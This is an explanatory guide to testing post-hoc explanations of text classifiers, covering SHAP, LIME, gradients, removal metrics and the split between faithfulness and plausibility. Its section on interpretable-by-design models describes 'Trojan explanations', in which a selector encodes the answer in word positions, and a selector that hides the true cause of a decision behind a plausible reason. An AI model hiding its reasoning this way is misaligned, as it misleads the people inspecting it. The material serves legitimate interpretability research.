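# Guidelines for Testing Post-Hoc Explanations of Text Models

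## What a post-hoc explanation is and why it is hard to test

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why a model gave a particular output. It can come from a separate procedure run on the model or from the model itself, as when a user asks a chatbot for its reasons. A neural network turns each word of a text into a list of numbers (a vector), passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic and returns a probability. Nobody can tell why the model gave its output just by looking at the arithmetic. A doctor deciding whether to act on a model's diagnosis would like to know what it was based on, and so would a developer who suspects a fault in the training data.

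For text, the commonest kind of explanation is a score on each word, and an attribution method is a procedure for assigning those scores. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a paper on a software library for comparing such methods, work through the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" Their classifier sorts text into negative, neutral and positive, and it gives this sentence a probability of 0.92 for positive. (The paper's prose has the model choosing "Negative"; the printed output contradicts it.) One attribution method, SHAP, yields these scores for the positive class:

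| Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A score above zero means the word pushed the model towards "positive", a score below zero means it pushed the other way, and the size shows how much. The row therefore implies that the two occurrences of "great" determined the classifier's verdict and that "nap", the word the joke depends on, had no effect. This claim is useful if it is true. Attanasio and colleagues take it as a sign that "great" pushes the classifier towards positive regardless of the surrounding words.

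For the same sentence and classifier, LIME, another attribution method, gives the second "great" a score of −0.24 and "nap" a score of 0.17. According to these scores, "great" counted against the positive classification and "nap" counted toward it, so a developer who had only LIME's scores would look for a different fault. Such conflicts are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order.

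### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to test whether a word mattered is to delete it and run the model again. Leave-one-out does this for each word in turn and scores the word by how much the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, tried it on film reviews and found many words with negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in the strongly positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Leave-one-out can miss the importance of words that are redundant with each other. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". If any one adjective is deleted, the other two still support the prediction, so each can look unimportant.

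Gradient methods score words without deleting any. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes slightly, and the usual score is the length of that gradient. This score is misleading where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it alone produced the output.

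Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) show in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* that this product estimates the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros, assuming the output keeps changing at its present rate as the vector shrinks to zero. The method approximates leave-one-out and takes little computation, but it is only as good as that assumption. On the toy function it still gives zero.

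Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which fixes this. The method needs a baseline that represents the absence of the input, and for text they suggest vectors of zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the distance between them. On the toy function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up exactly to the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline.

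LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the words to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. Each word's score is its weight in that sum.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It scores each word by adding the words to an empty sentence one at a time, measuring how much the output changes when that word is added, and averaging over every possible order. A sentence of seven tokens (words or punctuation marks) has 5,040 orders and one of twenty has more than two quintillion, so practical versions approximate this average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*,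 proposed SHAP values as the common quantity that several existing methods estimate. The scores sum to the model's output minus a reference output. For sentiment classification, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the output on an empty string as an example of a reference. The row in the table above sums to 0.98, which is more than the probability of 0.92 being divided, so its entries can't be raw shares of that probability, and only their signs and proportions are safe to interpret.

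Many text models represent a passage by mixing the representations of its words in varying proportions, called attention weights. The model computes these weights on every run anyway, and they look a lot like importance scores. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) give the example "This movie is great. I love it.", where "great" and "love" might have the highest weights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note in *ERASER* that each word's representation has usually taken in information from its neighbours by the time the model applies the weights, so a high weight at the position of "great" does not necessarily mean a high weight on the word "great".

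Two methods can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path between the two points. Shapley averaging gives each number half the credit, because it averages over both orders of raising the inputs, and in each order the output rises only when the second input is raised. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that a score has meaning only relative to those assumptions.

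### The missing answer key

An explanation can be good in different respects, and three come up throughout the literature. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and usefulness is how much it helps someone do a stated task. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and Lyu and colleagues use two extreme examples to show how much the two can differ. A printout of all the model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were asked which words they would rely on themselves, and their list was presented as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

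An evaluator can measure plausibility by asking people, and usefulness by watching how well they do the task. Faithfulness is harder to measure. A sentiment classifier is easy to score because each review comes with a label to compare with the classifier's output. Scoring an explanation the same way would take a list of the words the classifier relied on. No such list exists, and anyone who had one wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people can't use their own judgement instead, since they would already have to understand the model to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Zhou and Shah call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" for the same reason.

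Whether an explanation seems sensible is a poor test of whether it is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME attributed one of its predictions mainly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A sensible reader would judge that explanation wrong, but it probably looked odd because the classifier itself was odd. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so the word was a useful shortcut for predicting the class. That evidence comes from the training data and couldn't have been found by reading the explanation alone. It shows only that the shortcut was available, not that the classifier relied on it as heavily as LIME's weights suggest.

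The reverse case looks the same from outside. Lyu and colleagues imagine a sentiment model whose explanation gives more weight to "the" and "a" than to "awesome" and "great". Perhaps the model relies on function words because of a quirk in its training data, or it uses the sentiment words and the explanation is false.

Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem and turned from experiments to axioms, properties that a method can be proved to have. They write that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the input. One of their axioms requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs also differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Such proofs rule out some bad methods but don't identify a single good one. According to their paper, once averages over several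 paths are allowed, Shapley averaging also satisfies the axioms that otherwise single out integrated gradients, yet the two methods divide the credit differently in the example of the smaller number.

The remaining option is to test faithfulness indirectly. Every test measures something observable that should accompany faithfulness, and relies on the link between the two.

### The removal test

The most widely used substitute is the change in the model's output when words go missing. If the top-ranked words really produced the prediction, then taking them out should make the model less sure, and keeping them while throwing away the rest should leave it about as sure as before. DeYoung and colleagues built two scores on this idea for ERASER, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Write x for the input, f for the model's probability for the class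 it predicted on the full input, and k for the number of words to count as "top". Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(top k words only)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a high score means that the words were insufficient. Suppose the classifier's confidence for the nap sentence fell from 0.92 to 0.30 without the two occurrences of "great", and was 0.87 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness would be 0.62 and sufficiency 0.05, both good results for SHAP's top two words. Either score can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence rose when the words ranked as most important were removed.

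The choice of k affects the score, and two papers that report "comprehensiveness" can calculate it differently. DeYoung and colleagues either set k to the average length of the evidence that people marked in the dataset, or average the score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The ferret library first discards words with negative scores and then averages over steps of 10%, up to 100%.

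Even when scores are calculated the same way, they are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. On the film reviews in ERASER, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for randomly assigned scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. Zhou and Shah ran the same kind of test with a different model on single sentences from film reviews, averaging over every possible k. There, random scores alone reached a comprehensiveness of 0.218, higher than LIME's result in ERASER.

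Attanasio and colleagues used both scores to evaluate six variants of the methods described above on the nap sentence. The last row is standard integrated gradients, and the third row omits the final multiplication.

| Method | second "great" | "nap" | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
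| Integrated gradients, no multiplication | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| LIME | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.10 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

They conclude that SHAP best reflects the model's inner workings here, and that LIME and gradient times input give untrustworthy explanations. SHAP does have the best numbers for this one sentence, but the conclusion about LIME doesn't hold more generally. In ERASER, LIME had the best comprehensiveness on the film reviews, ahead of gradients and attention weights, and over Zhou and Shah's whole test set it averaged 0.682, ahead of SHAP at 0.612.

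The bottom row of the table reports a fall of 1.00 in a probability that started at 0.92, which is impossible. All seven of that method's scores are negative, and ferret discards negative scores before it removes any words, so there were no words left to remove or keep. The 0.00 and 1.00 appear to be the values the software returns for an empty list, though the paper doesn't comment on them. If so, they carry no information about the explanation.

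When a test removes the words an explanation marks as important, a drop in the model's confidence may not show that the explanation is faithful. A sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and confidence may fall for that reason alone. Whether a removal test measures faithfulness depends on how the words are removed and on what "important" means.

In 2019, questions like these led to a dispute over attention weights. One side argued that the weights fail as explanations, partly because they disagree with gradient scores, and the other side objected to the tests. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg published guidelines for evaluating faithfulness, the first of which is that evaluators should state which property they are testing. The same year, Liu and colleagues questioned the justification for judging one attribution method by another. They proposed defining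 importance first, then deriving both the method and the metric from that definition.

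## Deciding whether to test faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to show why evaluators should decide which property they are testing before they choose a test. The judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is false but convincing, the judge will act on it without suspicion. A false explanation that looked odd would do less harm, because the judge might ignore it. A study reporting only that people liked the program's explanations therefore leaves out what the judge most needs to know, which is whether they describe the program's actual reasoning.

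Jacovi and Goldberg complain that most papers never name the property they test, even when it is obvious from the method. They propose five guidelines for testing faithfulness:

1. State explicitly whether the test is of faithfulness or plausibility, and use a method that suits it.
2. Do not ask people to judge the quality of the explanations.
3. Do not use gold labels, which are answers that people have supplied as correct.
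4. Test models described as "inherently interpretable" in the same way as any others.
5. Do not infer faithfulness from how well users perform with the explanations.

Their paper is an opinion piece and supports these rules with arguments, not experiments. Some of the experiments came later.

### Human judgements and gold labels

People can't judge faithfulness directly, so their ratings must measure something else. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) note that annotators who rate explanations often disagree, and that their ratings mostly reflect what seems reasonable and appealing. For example, developers can train a second network on human-written explanations and have it explain a classifier's outputs. Its explanations will probably read well because it learned from human writing. But the training doesn't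 compare them with what the classifier did, so high ratings wouldn't show whether the explanations are faithful.

The case against gold labels is that an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. People mark the words that should lead to the correct answer, but when the model is wrong, its actual reasons may be quite different.

The classifier that rated "Great movie for a great nap!" as positive shows how an explanation can score well on faithfulness but disagree with human annotations. Atanasova and colleagues measure this agreement by average precision. For each word a person marked, they calculate the share of marked words among all the words the attribution method ranked at or above it, then average those shares. Suppose someone marks only "nap", because the joke depends on it. SHAP ranked "nap" last of the seven tokens, so its average precision is 1/7, or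 about 0.14, the lowest possible. Yet SHAP had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the six variants on that sentence. It may well have found the words that decided the classifier's rating, even though "nap" should have decided it.

Gold labels can also enter a test less visibly. To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues mask the top-ranked 10% of words, then 20% and so on up to 100%, and track how far the model's performance falls. Calculating performance requires gold labels because it depends on whether the model's answers are right. Suppose a single misleading word makes the model misclassify a review. A faithful explanation ranks that word first, but masking it corrects the answer and raises performance, so the explanation gets a worse score for being accurate. Comprehensiveness avoids this problem by tracking the model's probability for the class it predicted, whether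 or not that class was correct.

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters because models can rely on different evidence from people. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an apparent example using RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a document, a question and a set of possible answers. Ju and colleagues trained a model based on BERT, a widely used language model, on complete items, and it got 65.7% right on a development set held back from training. When they replaced every question in that set with an empty string, the same model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items, including 68.4% of those it had originally got right and 55.4% of those it had got wrong. On most of the items where the answer stayed the same, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1.

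One item asks about an author's attitude towards some industry awards and offers the options suspicious, positive, enthusiastic and indifferent. A person marking the evidence would presumably mark part of the question. If the model would have given the same answer without the question, a faithful explanation might give the question hardly any weight. That explanation would look absurd and score worse for agreement with the person's marking than one that falsely highlighted the question.

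The experiment is limited because deleting the question is itself a removal test on one large piece of the input. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the question, but the model may still have used it when it was there, since the document and the options may have supported the same answer independently. Ju and colleagues call the behaviour obviously different from that of humans, but they report no test of people on the same items without the questions, and a person could make a decent guess at some of them. The argument against human annotations still holds, because it only requires that models sometimes reach answers in ways that annotators wouldn't mark, and a rate of 64% makes it very likely that this model does.

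Ju and colleagues think human annotations can be some evidence about a model. Many attribution methods, including those based on gradients and on removing words, never use the annotations. If such a method's top words match the annotated ones, the match most likely comes from the model itself. But a mismatch is no evidence against the method, because the model may be relying on something strange.

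For the same reason, annotations can't rank methods by faithfulness. Ju and colleagues cite a restaurant review containing the words "used to be my favorite". The inventors of contextual decomposition argued that it was better than its rivals because only it scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person reads the phrase that way, but if the model had picked up "favorite" and missed the rest, this explanation would have been wrong, even though it looked the most sensible.

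### Language models as judges

Researchers still validate faithfulness metrics by asking for judgements of quality, and some now ask language models. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. Its method maps the associations between concepts at each layer to find where a wrong association overtakes the right one. On a benchmark of errors in using context, the method averages a faithfulness score of 0.71 across four small models, compared with 0.59 for the next best single method and 0.25 for LIME.

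The meaning of these numbers depends on the metric, which combines two components. One checks whether the explanation cites words with high gradient scores, so it compares one explanation with another. The other, "Agreement with Truth", checks whether the explanation's logic arrives at the correct conclusion. Taken literally, this compares the explanation with a gold label, which in a study of hallucinations is the conclusion the model failed to reach. In the paper's instructions for its judges, the criterion is instead whether the logic leads to the output the model gave, which would be a much better comparison.

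The main text reports that Bhatia and colleagues validated their evaluation "against human judgments (r = 0.92)". According to the appendix, this figure comes from five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as expert human annotators. The five models scored 100 explanations from 0 to 10. They agreed closely with each other, and their average score had a correlation of 0.9245 with the metric. Bhatia and colleagues add three further checks:

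- A small, informal study with people gave similar scores.
- The explanations had a correlation of 0.8942 with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out on the way to its answer.
- The metric's score dropped when they deliberately damaged a good explanation.

Bhatia and colleagues told the judges that faithfulness doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds plausible or whether the output is correct, and that the chain of thought is "not infallible ground truth". But the judges couldn't see the model's internal workings. They saw the prompt, the output, the explanation and sometimes the chain of thought. From these they could tell whether the explanation would account for the output, which is a judgement of plausibility. The instructions also listed the metric's own criteria, which may partly explain the high correlation.

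One of the paper's examples suggests how such a judgement can go wrong. The prompt states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra, then asks whether the capital is named Canberra. The model answers "No". Its explanation cites real-world geography instead of the prompt, and the model judges give it 2.15 out of 10, while people give it 3.30. The paper treats this as a case of low faithfulness. However, a model that ignored the prompt and relied on real-world geography would answer "No". The explanation may have accurately described bad reasoning, and the judges may have marked it down for that reasoning.

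The other checks don't establish whether the method's explanations are faithful either. A chain of thought is a self-explanation, so its faithfulness needs testing too. Damaging an explanation lowers its score because the metric responds to the components it measures, but this doesn't show that those components track the model's reasons. The method could still be more faithful than LIME, and its interventions on the model's internal representations provide the right sort of evidence.

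### A false explanation that helps its users

Many explanations are meant to help people decide when to accept a model's answer, so a natural test is whether people make better decisions with them. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this as a test of usefulness. To show that it doesn't test faithfulness, they imagine a system that explains its answers with a heat map, a copy of the text with the supposedly important words coloured. The system colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find coloured words more convincing than coloured punctuation, so they tend to accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones.

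For example, suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who always accepts its answer also gets 80 right, while one who reverses the answer whenever punctuation is coloured gets all 100. The explanations let the second user correct every error, even though each one marked randomly chosen tokens as important to the model.

The argument holds even though no real system knows in advance which of its answers are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results. Such correlations could easily arise unintentionally. Atanasova and colleagues count it in a method's favour if its scores reveal the model's confidence. They test this by predicting the confidence from the gap between a word's scores for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes.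 If confident answers are more often right, users can learn from the scores which answers to doubt, even when the scores are wrong about every word.

The same holds for a more careful measure of usefulness. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviews fifteen surveys and recommends comparing explanation methods by appropriate trust, which is how well users can tell correct predictions from mistaken ones and act accordingly. The imaginary heat map would get a perfect score, and deserve it if the aim is to reduce wrong decisions. Zhou and Shah argue for usefulness as a goal in its own right. But a developer who used the heat map to find out why the model fails would learn nothing.

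Jacovi and Goldberg leave one role for people in testing faithfulness. In forward simulation, which they take from work by Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will answer. The experimenter compares each prediction with the model's real output instead of asking people to rate the explanation, so the result doesn't depend on their taste. Researchers have since used a similar idea to test the explanations that language models give of themselves.

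Even so, the imaginary heat map could pass this test. Someone who knows the correct answer to a yes-or-no question and has noticed the pattern will predict that answer when words are coloured and the opposite when punctuation is, and will always be right. Forward simulation shows that an explanation carries information about the output, but not that its claims are true. The heat map would fail if people had to predict what happens when a coloured word is deleted, because those predictions would depend on its claims.

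### Models that are interpretable by design

Some researchers argue that developers should build models whose workings can be inspected, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Attention weights had a reputation for being inherently interpretable before researchers disputed it in 2019.

Researchers make a stronger claim about select-predict models, in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor gives an answer from those words alone. They usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, since the other words never reach the predictor. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two ways such an explanation can still mislead.

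Jacovi and Goldberg call the first a Trojan explanation. The selector might predict the answer and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by picking words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for another. The predictor could then give the answer without using the words' meaning. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict the decisions of three existing select-predict systems from only the positions of the selected words. On the news dataset AG News, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% for random guessing. On IMDB film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Its weakest result was 33.45%, about the same as the 33.33% expected from guessing.

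They concede that this doesn't prove that the predictors use the pattern. A pattern can also appear without a code. If reviewers tend to put their complaints last, a selector that picks words purely for their meaning will highlight the end of negative reviews more often. The results show that the positions carry information about the answer, so the design doesn't rule out a code.

In the second case, the selector makes the decision for one reason but passes a different one to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model classifying the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Its developers have trained the selector to choose the words that human annotators mark. In the training data, "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews, but annotators avoid marking it as a reason. So the selector reaches a negative verdict because of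 "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received only "disappointed", yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the verdict. Training the selector to match human annotations made its explanation more plausible and helped conceal the real cause.

### Why faithfulness may not be enough

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from these cases that faithfulness is an incomplete standard. Drawing on social science, they argue that people take from an explanation both an account of what caused what and an idea of the purpose behind it. They call the second "social attribution". Someone who sees highlighted words might read them as a summary, chosen before the model made its decision, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support that decision. Whether the highlights mislead depends partly on which way the person reads them.

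They illustrate this with a long, mixed review of a book holder and two fictional models that both label the review positive. One model highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. Suppose a user wants to dispute the decision and needs to know whether the product's sturdiness affected it. The user can't tell from the word "nice", because something outside the highlight may have led the selector to choose it. The summary is a safer guide only if the selector really was summarising.

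Jacovi and Goldberg define "aligned faithfulness" as requiring an explanation to describe accurately what caused the model's decision, and the model to behave as people would naturally understand from the explanation. In their proposed design, the model first makes a prediction from the full text. A selector then picks some of the words, and the system checks that the same model gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the decision, but not that they were its main cause. Jacovi and Goldberg also don't claim that the selected words include everything the model used.

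Jacovi and Goldberg reject requiring plausibility as well as faithfulness, although this might seem simpler because a Trojan explanation will often look strange. The user wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, and a system built to be plausible will produce convincing explanations for its mistakes too.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which builds on the idea of aligned faithfulness, calls social attribution a "double-edged sword" because it may promote plausibility without regard to faithfulness. It credits Jacovi and Goldberg with highlighting this problem. The problem could arise if an evaluator tested only whether explanations match people's expectations, but aligned faithfulness also requires explanations to be accurate. An evaluator could test both requirements by asking people what they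 think a highlight means and then checking that claim against the model's behaviour.

### Matching the evidence to the property

| Property | What to compare | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation's claims with what the model does when the evaluator changes its input or its training | Ratings by people or language models, agreement with annotations, users' results |
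| Plausibility | The explanation with the words people mark, or with people's ratings | The model's behaviour when words are removed |
| Usefulness | Users' results on a stated task with the explanation and without it | Users' satisfaction with the explanation |

Human annotations are the right evidence for plausibility, but agreement scores need to be compared with chance. In the data that Atanasova and colleagues used, annotators marked about 56 of the 835 tokens in the average film review and 10 of the roughly 20 in the average tweet. A random ranking would get an average precision of roughly 0.07 on such a review and a little over 0.5 on such a tweet, so a score of 0.5 would be well above chance for the reviews but no better than chance for the tweets. Atanasova and colleagues also assume that explanations closer to human annotations are easier for users to understand. This is reasonable,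 but an evaluator who wants to claim it should test it with users.

A test of usefulness has to specify what the explanation will be used for. Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and deciding whether to take its advice. The imaginary heat map would be excellent for deciding whether to take advice but useless for the other two, so a good result for one use doesn't show that an explanation will help with another.

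Asking users whether they are satisfied isn't enough to test faithfulness, plausibility or usefulness. Löfström and colleagues note that people can find explanations clear and satisfying and still accept the model's mistakes, so they prefer to measure what users do. They found no threshold for an acceptable level of appropriate trust in any of the fifteen surveys. Without a threshold, a comparison can show that one method helps users more than another, but not that either helps them enough.

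## Defining faithfulness first and deriving the metric from the definition

To test faithfulness, an evaluator must define what makes a word important to an output, and many attribution methods were introduced without such a definition. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance. By that definition, LIME's scores can't be wrong, because there is nothing to compare them with. There is also no standard for choosing its settings. The scores depend on which altered copies count as close to the original text, and *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, says it isn't clear what aspect of an explanation this choice should control.

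Liu and colleagues propose what they call the definition-driven pipeline, in which the researcher first defines "important" as an optimisation problem. The attribution method is then a way to solve that problem, and the metric measures how good the solution is. Researchers usually start with an idea for a method instead, then pick a metric and compare the new method with older ones, even though the methods and the metric may all serve different purposes.

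Their definitions share a template. Write x for the vectors of all the words in a text and f(x) for the model's probability for the class the evaluator wants to explain. Now look for an altered version of the text, x*, that makes this probability as low as possible:

minimise f(x*) over all permitted alterations x*

The important words are those that differ most between x and x*. The idea comes from adversarial attacks, in which researchers look for small changes to an input that make a model fail. What "important" means depends on which alterations the definition permits. Liu and colleagues work through three: shifting the word vectors slightly, erasing words and blocking attention.

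### Three definitions of importance

Under the small-shift definition, every word vector can move in any direction, provided the total distance is no more than a small number ε:

minimise f(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Over such a short distance the output changes almost in a straight line, so

f(x*) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x* − x)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient. The output falls fastest when the shift points directly against the gradient, so the best shift of length ε is −ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. A word's importance is the distance its own vector moves, which is proportional to the length of that word's part of the gradient. This is the ordinary gradient score. The metric comes from the same problem: apply the shift that the explanation gives, and measure the drop f(x) − f(x*).

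Liu and colleagues derive two refinements from this definition. Smooth gradient averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, because the gradient at a single point may be erratic. Iterative gradient takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

The erasure definition treats each word as a unit. The evaluator can erase up to s words by setting their vectors to zero:

minimise f(x without S), where S contains at most s words

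Trying every possible set of words takes too long for all but the shortest texts, so the methods approximate. Erasing word n changes its vector from xₙ to 0, and putting that change into the straight-line formula gives

f(x) − f(x without word n) ≈ ∇ₙf(x) · xₙ

where ∇ₙf(x) is the word's part of the gradient. The right-hand side is gradient times input. Because the approximation treats each word's effect as separate from the others, the best set is simply the s words with the largest products. Integrated gradients solves the same problem more accurately, by dividing the path from the real vectors to the zeros into short pieces and applying the formula to each piece. The metric is the actual drop, f(x) − f(x without S), which is comprehensiveness with zero vectors as the removal operator.

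The blocked-attention definition zeroes up to s of the model's attention weights without changing the words, again to make the output as low as possible. The method, RankMask, blocks the s largest weights, and the metric is the resulting drop in output. Liu and colleagues give no approximation argument for RankMask, so it depends on the assumption that the largest weights matter most.

The small-shift and erasure definitions can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each word's vector is a single number, and that the output is a constant plus 0.1 times the number for word A plus 0.4 times the number for word B. Let the numbers be 4 for A and 0.5 for B. The gradient is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so it ranks B first. This is correct under the small-shift definition, because shifting B's number by 0.1 changes the output by 0.04, while the same shift to A's number changes it by only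 0.01. Gradient times input ranks A first, which is correct under the erasure definition, because erasing A removes 0.4 from the output, while erasing B removes 0.2.

### Methods do best on their own metric

Liu and colleagues tested six methods under all three metrics. Three of the methods were for small shifts, two were for erasure, and the sixth was RankMask. The datasets were film-review sentences, Yelp reviews and news articles. For each dataset, they trained BERT, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) and an LSTM with attention. They averaged each result over 300 test examples.

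Methods tended to do best under the metric that shared their definition of faithfulness. The three gradient methods did best when the metric shifted the vectors slightly, gradient times input and integrated gradients did best when it erased words, and RankMask did best when it blocked attention. When neither of two methods matched the metric, their order was more or less arbitrary. For example, integrated gradients was better than gradient times input under the erasure metric, but not consistently better under the small-shift metric.

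This result is close to inevitable, since a method that approximately solves a problem should score well on that problem. A comparison across definitions, such as smooth gradient against integrated gradients, therefore shows mainly which metric the evaluator chose. Comparisons within a definition are more informative because they show which method solves the stated problem more accurately. Iterative gradient did best of the methods for small shifts, and integrated gradients improved when it divided the path into more pieces, especially on BERT.

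Liu and colleagues apply this to the 2019 dispute over attention weights. The weights and the gradient scores rest on different definitions, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is unfaithful. But this isn't a full defence of attention weights. To present them as showing which input words the output depended on is to make a claim about erasure, and RankMask did worse than gradient times input and integrated gradients on the erasure metric.

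A metric can also favour a method by testing one of the method's own axioms. Sarpong and Commey describe a test of whether the scores add up to the right total. Integrated gradients passes this test automatically, whether or not it divides the credit among the words correctly.

### How many words to remove

Even when two evaluators agree that importance means the effect of removing words, they can still reach opposite verdicts. Take an invented sentiment classifier and the text "great superb film", with these probabilities for "positive":

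| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| great superb film | 0.95 |
| superb film | 0.93 |
| great film | 0.92 |
| great superb | 0.85 |
| great | 0.83 |
| superb | 0.84 |
| film | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "film" a score of 0.10, "superb" 0.03 and "great" 0.02, so it ranks them film, superb, great. Compare this with the ranking superb, great, film:

| Ranking | Drop after removing the top word | Drop after removing the top two |
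|---|---|---|
| film, superb, great | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| superb, great, film | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The ranking with "film" first is better if the evaluator removes one word, but the ranking with "superb" first is much better if the evaluator removes two. The model can rely on either "great" or "superb", so removing one barely matters, but removing both leaves it with no positive evidence. Neither ranking is wrong, because finding the single word whose removal matters most is a different task from finding the words whose joint removal matters most.

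Sufficiency reverses the result. With only the top word kept, the drop is 0.45 for "film" and 0.11 for "superb", so the ranking with "superb" first is better. With the top two words kept, the ranking with "film" first is better, with a drop of 0.02 compared to 0.10. An evaluator who set k to 1 and reported both scores would find that one explanation is better on comprehensiveness and the other on sufficiency.

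*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible for any two of three common metrics: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity treats the scores as predictions of how the output changes when words are altered. It sums the scores of the altered words, weighted by how much each one changed, and averages the squared difference between this sum and the actual change in output. In the invented example, the leave-one-out scores perfectly predict the effect of removing any single word, but they predict a drop of 0.05 for removing "great" and "superb" together, when the actual drop is 0.45. Infidelity can therefore be low or high depending on whether the evaluator's alterations include pairs of words.

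### The metric as a hidden attribution method

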